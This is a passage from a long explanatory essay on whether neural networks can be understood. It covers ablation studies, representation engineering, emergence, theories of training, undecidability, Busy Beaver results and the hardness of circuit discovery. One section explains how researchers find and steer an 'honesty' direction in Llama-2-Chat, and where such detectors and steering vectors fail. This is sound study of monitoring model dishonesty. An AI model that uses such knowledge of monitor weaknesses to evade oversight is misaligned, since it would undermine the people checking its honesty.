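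Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field has produced little in more than a decade of work, and they call the returns "roughly nonexistent". In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a clear pattern. The pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found components that seemed to handle one task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's list is irrelevant, since it includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter and do not describe a network's inner workings. They were also writing in May 2025, before OpenAI's researchers used a circuit for closing brackets to predict a model's mistakes.

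Their strongest evidence comes from experiments that remove whole layers from a network. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had already concluded in *Representation Engineering*, which Hendrycks co-authored, that such results are incompatible with explaining a network purely by its circuits. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an experiment in which deleting any single layer of a transformer except the first hardly affected its predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without retraining.

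This tolerance has limits. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), researchers removed more and more layers and tested each shortened model on a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores stayed level for a while, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after about half the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, but after only about a fifth in the Qwen models.

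A reductionist can explain much of this from the way the parts connect. The residual stream carries its existing contents past each layer, so deleting one layer of 32 removes only a few terms from a long sum, and the later layers still receive roughly their normal input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* notes that some image networks with the same kind of bypass also tolerate the loss of a layer, whereas similar networks without the bypass do not.

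Networks that tolerate the loss of layers can also contain circuits. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) examines a language model that is not a transformer. The researchers repeatedly removed the least important layer and could discard about half the layers with little effect on the task whose circuit they were studying, though two particular layers were indispensable. GPT-2 small, in which Wang and colleagues had found their circuit for the same task, could also lose about half its layers. Zou and colleagues' word "incompatible" is therefore too strong.

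Redundancy between layers is a more serious problem for ablation. If two layers do similar work, removing either one changes little, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. A circuit diagram drawn from such experiments may leave out redundant parts. Removing parts can mislead people even about a microprocessor, whose design is known.

### Finding a direction for honesty

Zou and colleagues propose starting from the pattern of activity across many neurons. Their method, representation engineering, involves finding a pattern that goes with some concept and changing it to control what the model does.

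To find a pattern for honesty, researchers run a chat model on the same text twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and record a layer's activations each time. Subtracting the dishonest activations from the honest ones cancels most of what the two runs share, such as the topic. Suppose the layer had only two neurons. A sentence about Paris might give (5, 1) under the honest instruction and (3, 0) under the dishonest one, a difference of (2, 1). A sentence about bees might give quite different activations, (1, 4) and (−1, 3), but the same difference.

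Real differences vary from one text to the next. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other one, so that the differences fall on both sides of zero. They then use principal component analysis to find the line along which the differences spread out most. The direction of this line is the "reading vector", $v$. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough.

To judge how honest the model is being on a new text, they take its activations $R$, multiply each by the matching entry of $v$, and add up the results. With $v$ = (2, 1), activations of (4, 3) score 11 and activations of (2, 2) score 6, so the first set lies further in the honest direction. To make the model more honest, they add $v$ to its activations, and to make it less honest they subtract it. They can also delete the concept by removing only the part of $R$ that lies along $v$:

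$$R' = R - \frac{R^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

Applied to (4, 3), this gives (−0.4, 0.8), which scores exactly 0.

Zou and colleagues tested steering on two sizes of Meta's chat model Llama-2-Chat, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw common misconceptions from people and from models trained on people's writing. In the version they used, a model gets a question right if it gives the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. To keep the test fair, they found the reading vector using unrelated instructions. They also tried a "contrast vector", which they computed separately for each input by running the model on it with two prompts, one asking for a truthful answer and one for an untruthful one.

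| Method | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

Telling the models to be truthful had not raised their scores, so the gains are impressive for 2023. The contrast vector did much better than the reading vector, but required more than three times the computation. The reading vector, a single fixed direction for honesty, produced only 6.5 of the 18.1 points gained by the larger model. We also cannot conclude from the score that the direction represents honesty, because models do better on TruthfulQA when they reject popular beliefs, and a direction for scepticism might have raised the score as well.

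Zou and colleagues found other reasons for caution. They identified the direction in a model's activations that most accurately classified situations by how pleasant they were, but strengthening or suppressing it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Their detector for immorality also gave a false alarm on the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage.

Later work has found that steering vectors work on average but often fail on individual inputs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a simple form of the method on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of an AI assistant. On some inputs the vectors did nothing or pushed the model the wrong way, and some behaviours hardly responded at all. Steering was less reliable when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in different directions,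 and when activations for examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the steering direction. Braun concludes that the model's representation of an unreliably steered behaviour is often too complicated for a single direction to capture.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that short explanations of a network miss the unusual cases, where the risks are. Braun's results show that steering vectors have the same weakness. A developer who checked only a vector's average effect would not know which inputs it fails on, just as someone who measured only warm gases would not know about condensation. Both of Braun's warning signs, however, come from patterns across many neurons. He improved the high-level account through closer measurement, without tracing any circuit.

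### What emergence could mean for a language model

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that, because of emergence, studying a complex system at a higher level is often enough to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky had objected to this use of "emergence" in an earlier essay, *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He accepts that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, because a detailed theory explains how. But he argues that saying only "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" makes no prediction, since everything larger than a quark arises from smaller things. When a reader offered superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence, Yudkowsky agreed, but said that non-superconductivity was also an example.

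*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that the word "emergence" is informative because it means that the whole has properties its parts lack. *Is Emergence Magic?* argues that Yudkowsky criticized weak versions of the idea and ignored its leading defenders. Anderson's version is certainly harder to criticize, because he explained why large collections of atoms settle into states less symmetrical than the laws that govern them, and his explanation doesn't depend on the word "emergence". Yudkowsky's criticism does apply when people say that an AI model has emergent properties without saying which ones.

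Around 2022, "emergence" in AI usually meant a sudden jump in a test score. Wei and colleagues used the word for abilities that large models have, small models lack, and could not be predicted from the small models' scores. On adding three-digit numbers, for example, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that several such jumps became smooth with a more gradual measure of success. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^4$, so scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to $p$ = 32%, 53% and 95%, a more gradual rise. Other researchers doubt that this explains all the jumps.

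Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this argument was about the wrong thing. In their field, complex systems, emergence requires a coarse-graining rather than a jump. A coarse-graining replaces many low-level variables with a few higher-level ones that still predict well. The new variables must "screen off" the old ones, meaning that once we know the new variables, learning the old ones would not improve the prediction. Fluid dynamics does this for molecules, and the rule of addition does it for the four-bit adder. Once we know that the inputs are 11 and 6, knowing the voltages doesn't help us predict the final sum. This definition of emergence would satisfy Yudkowsky, since anyone who claims emergence has to produce the variables and show that they predict something.

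By this standard a test score cannot establish emergence in a language model, because it does not measure how the network is organised inside. Krakauer and colleagues consider a better candidate, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves alone and formed an internal representation of the board, but they find the evidence incomplete. Another study concluded that the supposed board was really a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model used it to choose its moves. Zou and colleagues cite the same line of work more favourably, because researchers had changed the model's play by editing the representation. Both assessments depend on what happens inside the network, so experts on complex systems are asking for much the same evidence that mechanistic interpretability researchers try to collect.

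Krakauer and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the comparison with weather. The molecules in air are nearly identical and follow simple rules, so averages capture most of what matters. In a neural network, training adjusts every weight individually to fit a huge amount of text. The order in the network comes largely from the data, and in the extreme case the network could match the details of the data one by one without forming any compact model. It would then have no equivalent of pressure or temperature. Whether real language models are like this is an empirical question that can't be settled by analogy with weather or psychology.

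### What is left to disagree about

Much of the disagreement comes from mistaking claims of weak emergence for claims of strong emergence. Anderson believed that the laws governing the parts hold everywhere, so he was not proposing strong emergence. Strong emergence is even less plausible in a trained network, because anyone with the weights can compute the output for any input. Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the whole is more than the sum of its parts is defensible if it means that parts do things together that they don't do alone. No reductionist denies this. For example, the gates in the adder do not add until someone connects them. Philosophers disagree about whether levels exist in the world or only in our descriptions of it, but the answer makes no difference to any experiment described here.

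Distinguishing the two kinds of emergence does not settle how simple a large network's behaviour is. Bedau calls behaviour weakly emergent only if it can be derived solely by simulation, while Krakauer and colleagues require that a shorter description exist. The glider in the Game of Life, whose path is predictable, fits their definition but not Bedau's, while the R pentomino, which he could only simulate, fits Bedau's. If a language model is mostly like the R pentomino, neither starting from higher levels nor starting from the components will give the understanding that people hope for.

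If it is more like the glider, the two sides still differ on when to trust a high-level pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott would trust one that lets people monitor and control a model, and would move funding from circuits to finding more such patterns. Zou and colleagues would check each pattern with tests much like the three that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use, plus a fourth that checks whether putting a removed pattern back repairs the loss. A reductionist would also want to know which components produce the pattern and which use it, and would try to predict from them where it will fail, as the gas derivation does for pressure. The bracket circuit is a small success of this kind, but nobody has yet done the same for honesty. Braun can already say which behaviours are likely to resist steering. To improve on that, a circuit-level account would have to predict the individual inputs on which steering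 fails.

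## The view that training, not the trained network, is what can be understood

People who trace circuits and people who look for patterns across many neurons both study a network after training. Others think it is better to study the training itself. The program that trains a network is short, and students learn what every line does.

### The recipe and the weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued for this view in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording could inspect every weight but could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

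Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short account of a trained network exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, where adding more rules to any small set would still improve play a great deal. They expect knowledge of the everyday world to be more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network that uses them has to store them.

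Lillicrap and Kording therefore divide a trained network into principles and data. The principles are the architecture (how the neurons connect), the objective (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and the learning rule (how the weights change). A few equations can express all three, and someone who knows them can rebuild the network or adapt it to a new task. The weights alone are of little use except to run the network on its old task. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

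The essay leaves open the possibility that trained networks can be understood. It suggests that success would mean having a language for describing trained networks that let people write a powerful one directly, without training it. Olah and colleagues did this on a very small scale a year later, when they set the weights of curve detectors by hand, but nobody has written a capable language model that way.

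However, a short description of how something is produced doesn't necessarily explain it. The rules of the Game of Life take two sentences, but Bedau still had to run the R pentomino to see what it would do. Similarly, the training code, the data and the random starting weights together determine the finished network, but knowing them explains very little if the only way to find out what they produce is to train the network. An understanding of training has to let people predict something about the result, which they can do for one simple kind of network.

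### Why learning comes in steps

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks, whose neurons only multiply and add, without the usual adjustment of negative totals. A linear network with two layers of weights can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns quite differently.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a network that has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern in which properties occur together separates the animals, which can move, from the plants, which can't. A weaker pattern separates the canary, which can fly, from the salmon, which can swim. The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits the data into such patterns and gives each a strength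 $s$.

For a single pattern, the signal passes through a weight $a$ in the first layer and a weight $b$ in the second, so the strength the network has learned so far is $u = ab$. Training by gradient descent changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error, here $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

The time constant $\tau$ is larger when training takes smaller steps. By the product rule, $u$ changes at the rate $(a^2+b^2)(s-u)/\tau$. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so $a^2+b^2 = 2u$ and

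$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2u(s-u)}{\tau}$$

To solve this, we collect the terms in $u$ on one side and integrate from the starting value $u_0$:

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

The table shows a strong pattern with $s = 4$ and a weak one with $s = 1$ over time, measured in units of $\tau$. Both start at $u = 0.001$. The last column is the sum of $(s-u)^2$ over the two patterns.

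| Time | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 17.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 1.708 | 0.007 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 3.904 | 0.020 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 3.998 | 0.052 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.000 | 0.288 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 0.749 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 0.957 | 0.002 |

The error hardly moves at first, then falls steeply, then almost stops falling until the network learns the weak pattern. The strong pattern reaches half its final strength at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. The delays occur because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, so neither can change quickly when both are close to zero. Their product grows exponentially at first, at a rate four times as high for the strong pattern as for the weak one. Growth stops when $u$ gets close to $s$ because almost no error is left to correct.

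A network with a single layer of weights has no such delays. A pattern's strength $u$ starts at zero and follows $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, so every pattern, strong or weak, reaches 63% of its final strength at $t=\tau$.

Broad distinctions usually account for more of the data than fine ones, so the two-layer network learns them first. For a while, it increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has separated animals from plants but not yet birds from fish. The prediction fades once the network learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, and prove that a single-layer network never goes through such a phase.

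The formula is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering. In simulations, networks that started from small random weights followed it closely. A network with nonlinear neurons also followed it closely on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) that results like this one are the beginnings of a general theory. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that predict how things move. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers choose the architecture, data, objective and learning rule and can record every weight at every step. Training is hard to understand because these parts interact in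 complicated ways.

Their evidence includes linear networks and regularities that researchers found by measuring real networks. One regularity concerns the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as the weights move away from a minimum. In a direction with curvature $c$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If $\eta$ is 0.02, a curvature of 90 gives a factor of −0.8, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer to the minimum, while a curvature of 110 gives −1.2, so each jump lands further away. The boundary is at $2/\eta$, which is 100 in this example. In experiments on three architectures, the largest curvature rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then stayed there. Theorists explain that it stops rising because the growing jumps push the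 weights towards flatter regions, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

Other results concern whether a network forms features at all. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons was trained to imitate a network with three. When the researchers scaled its output by 0.1, its neurons moved a long way and clustered around the directions that the three neurons used. When they scaled it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues call the first regime "rich" and the second "lazy". An interpretability researcher would find very few learned features in the lazy network, and theory can predict this from the output scale alone.

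The theory of very wide networks also lets engineers choose a learning rate on a small model and keep it for a much larger one. Large models follow scaling laws too. Each tenfold increase in training data, for example, multiplies the loss by about the same factor, but nobody can reliably calculate that factor in advance. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that different networks come to represent things in similar ways, as Olah and colleagues had suggested, but they note that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

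This makes a good case that training has laws, but they mostly concern averages over many weights or examples. Simon and colleagues intend this focus on averages, and compare a theory of every detail of a network to a map as large as the country. They also concede that there is not yet a general solvable model of networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their data, as practical networks are.

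Unlike Lillicrap and Kording, they see value in studying both training and the trained network. They hope learning mechanics will be the physics of neural networks and mechanistic interpretability the biology. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats using a photograph's pixels, so researchers have to look inside a network to learn what its parts mean. Learning mechanics could then establish when the assumptions behind such work hold, for instance that features correspond to directions. Interpretability also gives theorists specific findings to explain. After researchers found networks that add numbers by representing them as points on circles, theorists began to work out why training produces such networks.

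Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. Its main measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Near a trained network, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the network's own shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the range of such settings is $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ wide, so $\lambda$ is ½. For the flatter loss $w^4$, it is ¼. Researchers take a lower value to mean a simpler solution. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights, and divides the run into five stages at the points where the coefficient's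 curve levels off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences, and by step 17,000 it had formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Finding the stage boundaries did not require knowing about these mechanisms. But the study found no significant change in the last stage, and existing theories do not explain why the coefficient fell during one of the others. The experiment also shows only that changes in the coefficient coincide with changes in the model, not that they drive them, as the title claims.

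### From the recipe to one model

A law about a model's average loss is little help in determining whether that model will handle a given request safely. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

This objection does not apply to the linear network, where the theory gives the network's prediction for every animal and plant at every moment of training, including the flying salmon. But even there, Saxe and colleagues could determine the activations of the middle layer only up to an arbitrary rotation, so two networks with the same training data can give the same answers while their individual neurons do different things.

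In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network can do this by checking that every bracket closes properly, or just by checking that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and different networks trained on it learned different rules. People could not tell from the training recipe which rule a given network had learned, but they could find out by testing it on the string ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but does not close properly. With a large language model, people often don't know which rules to suspect, so they don't know what to test.

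Wang and Murfet's main result is more encouraging for the study of training. They estimated how each training string affected the local learning coefficient of each solution, then changed the mix of strings to make the unwanted rule more complex to learn. This shifted the proportion of networks that learned each rule. In a language model with 3 million weights, they made the induction circuit form sooner by making certain tokens count more in training, and delayed or prevented it by making them count less. This is stronger evidence than Hoogland and colleagues had, because Wang and Murfet changed the cause and watched the effect. In the bracket experiment, though, their control was statistical. They could change how often networks learned each rule, but not predict which rule a particular network would learn.

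The other difficulty is the data. Lillicrap and Kording admit that someone who heard every image and label in a training set read out would still not understand the whole. Their recipe is short partly because it only refers to the training data, where most of the network's information comes from. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of learning also needs a theory of data. They report that models often seem to learn from a small set of summary statistics, but which statistics matter for natural data is still an open problem.

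The linear network gives an idea of how much such a summary could explain. In one of Saxe and colleagues' simulations, the data consisted of 32 items with 1,000 features each, and the order and timing of learning depended on at most 32 strengths. But working out what the network had learned about a particular item would also require the patterns themselves, which take up about as much space as the data. A good summary of the text on the internet might predict when a language model will learn grammar, but not whether it knows the song about the red balloons.

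## The view that logic and computation set limits

Logicians and computer scientists have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and they have strong grounds for thinking that no fast method can answer certain others. Some people conclude that nobody will ever fully understand an advanced AI system, but whether they are right depends on what each proof assumes. By contrast, people who trace circuits, look for higher-level patterns or study training all expect better methods to bring better explanations.

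### Questions that no program can answer

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose someone had written such a program, H, which takes the text of a program and an input, and always returns either "halts" or "runs for ever". They could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H returns "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H returns. H is wrong about this case whichever answer it gives, so it can't exist.

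In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property of the function that a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program returns the word "balloon" for at least one input. Given a program *p* and an input *x*, someone could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs *p* on *x*, and returns "balloon" if *p* finishes. The new program has the property exactly when *p* halts on *x*, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for every other property that Rice's theorem covers.

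Both theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. Neither rules out proofs about particular programs, such as the algebraic proof for the four-bit adder. Rice's theorem also applies only to what a program computes, not to how it does so. A carry-lookahead adder has the same input-output table as an ordinary one, so the theorem does not cover which design a chip uses. Some questions about how a program works are still undecidable, such as whether a given line will ever run.

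Neither theorem applies to a fixed neural network with a limited input. The network performs a set number of operations and stops, and someone could in principle try every possible input. This is impractical because even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about $10^{47}$ cases. But people can sometimes prove properties of a system without trying every case, as they can for the adder.

A chatbot writes by adding each new token to its input and running the network again, so its text could in theory go on for ever. The theorems apply to such a model only if we assume that the text has no maximum length, the model can refer back to all of it, and the model's arithmetic becomes more precise as the text grows. Under these idealised assumptions, some transformers can simulate any computer program. No general method could then determine from a prompt whether such a model will ever stop or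 ever write a given word, such as "balloon".

Real models have limited memory and precision, so the undecidability of the halting problem does not strictly apply to them. For example, if a model sees only the last ten tokens and always chooses the most probable next one, it must return to an earlier sequence of ten within about $10^{47}$ steps, and after that it repeats itself. A laptop's memory is finite too, but nobody considers the halting problem harmless for that reason. Programmers can usually tell that their programs will stop because they mostly write ones simple enough to reason about. No theorem settles whether training produces networks that people can reason about in the same way.

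### Small machines that nobody can settle

Even a small program can be hard to reason about. The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, provides examples. It concerns Turing machines, which are very simple model computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. For each state and each symbol it might read, an instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

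Here is a machine with two states, A and B, that writes 1 at every step. In state A, it moves right if it read 0 and left if it read 1, then goes to B. In state B, it moves left and goes to A if it read 0, and it moves right and halts if it read 1. The table shows what it does when it starts on a tape of zeros.

| Step | State | Reads | Moves | Four cells of tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
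| 1 | A | 0 | right | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | left | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | left | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | left | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | right | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | right, halts | 1 1 1 1 |

The Busy Beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with *n* states takes when started on a tape of zeros. For example, $S(2) = 6$. Anyone who knew $S(n)$ could run an *n*-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt. No program can compute $S(n)$ for every *n*, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

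Mathematicians can still work out individual Busy Beaver values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that every five-state machine still running at that point would run forever. An online group, most of whose members have no academic post, finished the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes their method. There are 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the instructions for five states. After excluding duplicates and variations in instructions that a machine never uses, the group had to determine whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 machines halts. They verified the whole proof with Coq, a proof-checking program.

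Since no method works for all machines, they wrote many "deciders", each of which settles a large family. Most deciders look for a simple set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. For example, if a machine starts in state A and responds to a 0 by moving right and staying in state A, the set "in state A, with only zeros from here to the right" is enough to prove that it will run for ever on a blank tape. Such a description can be much coarser than the machine's actual history, so a proof can succeed where simulation would never end. None of the deciders could settle the last 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps.

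With six states the problem becomes far harder. Whether one six-state machine, Antihydra, halts depends on a puzzle about whole numbers. Start at 8. If the current number $x$ is even, replace it with $3x/2$, and if it is odd, replace it with $(3x-1)/2$. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if, at any point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even numbers come up as randomly as coin tosses, the chance that this ever happens is less than 1 in $10^{224{,}000{,}000}$, but nobody has proved that it won't. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such estimates can mislead, because bad probabilistic models have given a 100% chance of halting to certain machines that later turned out never to halt.

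They predict that nobody will ever prove the value of $S(6)$. As of 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines still needed a formal proof, counting equivalent machines once, according to BusyBeaverWiki, which the same community maintains. But people keep settling individual machines, and AI systems now help write the formal proofs. In April 2026, a contributor used one to formalize the solution to a puzzle behind a machine with two states and five symbols, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(2,5)*.

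For some larger machines, the obstacle is the axioms of mathematics. One can build a machine that goes through every possible proof in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds a contradiction. The machine presumably runs for ever, but proving this would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The first explicit machine of this general kind, in 2016, had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known had 432. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four new records in October 2026, the latest a 215-state machine on 21 October. Several of their discoverers used AI systems to find the machines or to check them formally. The smallest possible number of states is at least six, since the five-state problem is solved. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works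 on these questions, had conjectured that it is at most 20, but wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower his estimate.

These results refute the idea that a system with only a few parts, all of them known, must be easy to predict. They do not show that such systems are impossible to understand. People know exactly what the 215-state machine is for and how it works, and anyone who assumes that set theory is consistent can conclude at once that it never halts. Antihydra also has a short and accurate higher-level description, but no one has proved whether it runs forever. If understanding a system requires predicting its behaviour in every case, as Sharkey and colleagues' definition suggests, then Antihydra is not fully understood. That requirement seems too strict, since anyone can work out Antihydra's state after any number of steps they have time to compute.

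The link to trained networks is also indirect. Busy Beaver researchers search through all machines for the ones that run longest or are hardest to analyse. Training selects networks that predict text or classify images in a fixed number of operations, and there is no obvious reason for these networks to resemble Antihydra.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A program may be able to answer a question in principle but take far too long to do so. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of a network. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons, which are also components of transformers, so the results apply to neuron-level searches in language models too.

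One of their problems is to find a small "sufficient circuit". The researcher has a network $M$, an input $x$ and a size limit $u$, and wants a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input:

$$C(x) = M(x), \qquad |C| \le u$$

Checking a proposed circuit is easy because it takes only one run, but finding one is harder because the number of candidates grows rapidly with the size of the network. A network of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion sets of ten neurons, and a network of 1,000 has about $6 \times 10^{139}$ sets of 100.

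Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that always solved the problem in time growing no faster than a fixed power of the network's size would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems, many of which people have worked on for decades without success. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. On similar assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast algorithms that come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, ones that get as close as desired in exchange for more time, and ones that use chance or occasionally fail.

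The table gives their results for circuits that need to work only on particular inputs.

| What the researcher wants to find | Result |
|---|---|
| A few neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | Hard, even to approximate |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard, even to approximate |
| A few neurons whose activations, copied from one input, make the network give that input's output on others | Hard, even to approximate |
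| A few neurons that overlap every circuit able to produce the output | Hard, even to approximate |
| Whether the output survives removing any few neurons from a chosen group | Hard in general, feasible if the group is small |
| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Feasible |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another | Feasible |

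Researchers can feasibly find a circuit with one neuron known to be essential by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. For a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs. The resulting circuit gives the right output and fails without the restored neuron, but it may contain hundreds of others that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think popular automated methods work in much the same way, since they remove components whose loss has little effect, and that this explains why the circuits these methods find are often larger than necessary.

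The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may then require an enormous search. A circuit that passes all the tests on one dataset can therefore fail elsewhere, as researchers have observed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits one method found in transformers changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

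These hardness results all concern the worst case. They establish that any fast algorithm would fail on some networks, but not that training produces such networks. Satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, is also NP-hard, but existing programs solve many large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several of their problems can be translated into satisfiability, so researchers could try those programs on them. They accept that real networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far points the other way. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because when an automated search finds an unfaithful circuit, the network may be hard to analyse or the search may just be poor.

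People can produce hard cases deliberately, since cryptography makes it possible to write programs whose workings no feasible inspection recovers.

A researcher also doesn't need the smallest circuit to explain a network. Nanda and colleagues explained modular addition by noticing waves in the weights, guessing the algorithm and testing it, rather than by searching through sets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues' results give no reason to think that researchers will run out of such guesses, but they do count against hopes of automating the search with a guarantee of success on every network.

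### Computation without shortcuts

The mathematician and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has proposed a limit, computational irreducibility, that applies even to systems anyone can run. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do faster than by carrying out its steps. The idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence.

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the rule he calls rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, we can skip most of the work. After 1,024 steps, for example, the row contains exactly two 1s, one 1,024 places to the left of the start and the other 1,024 places to the right. In rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour was 1 and both the cell itself and its right neighbour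 were 0, or if its left neighbour was 0 and at least one of the other two was 1. The first five rows are:

| Steps | Row, from the first 1 to the last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 |
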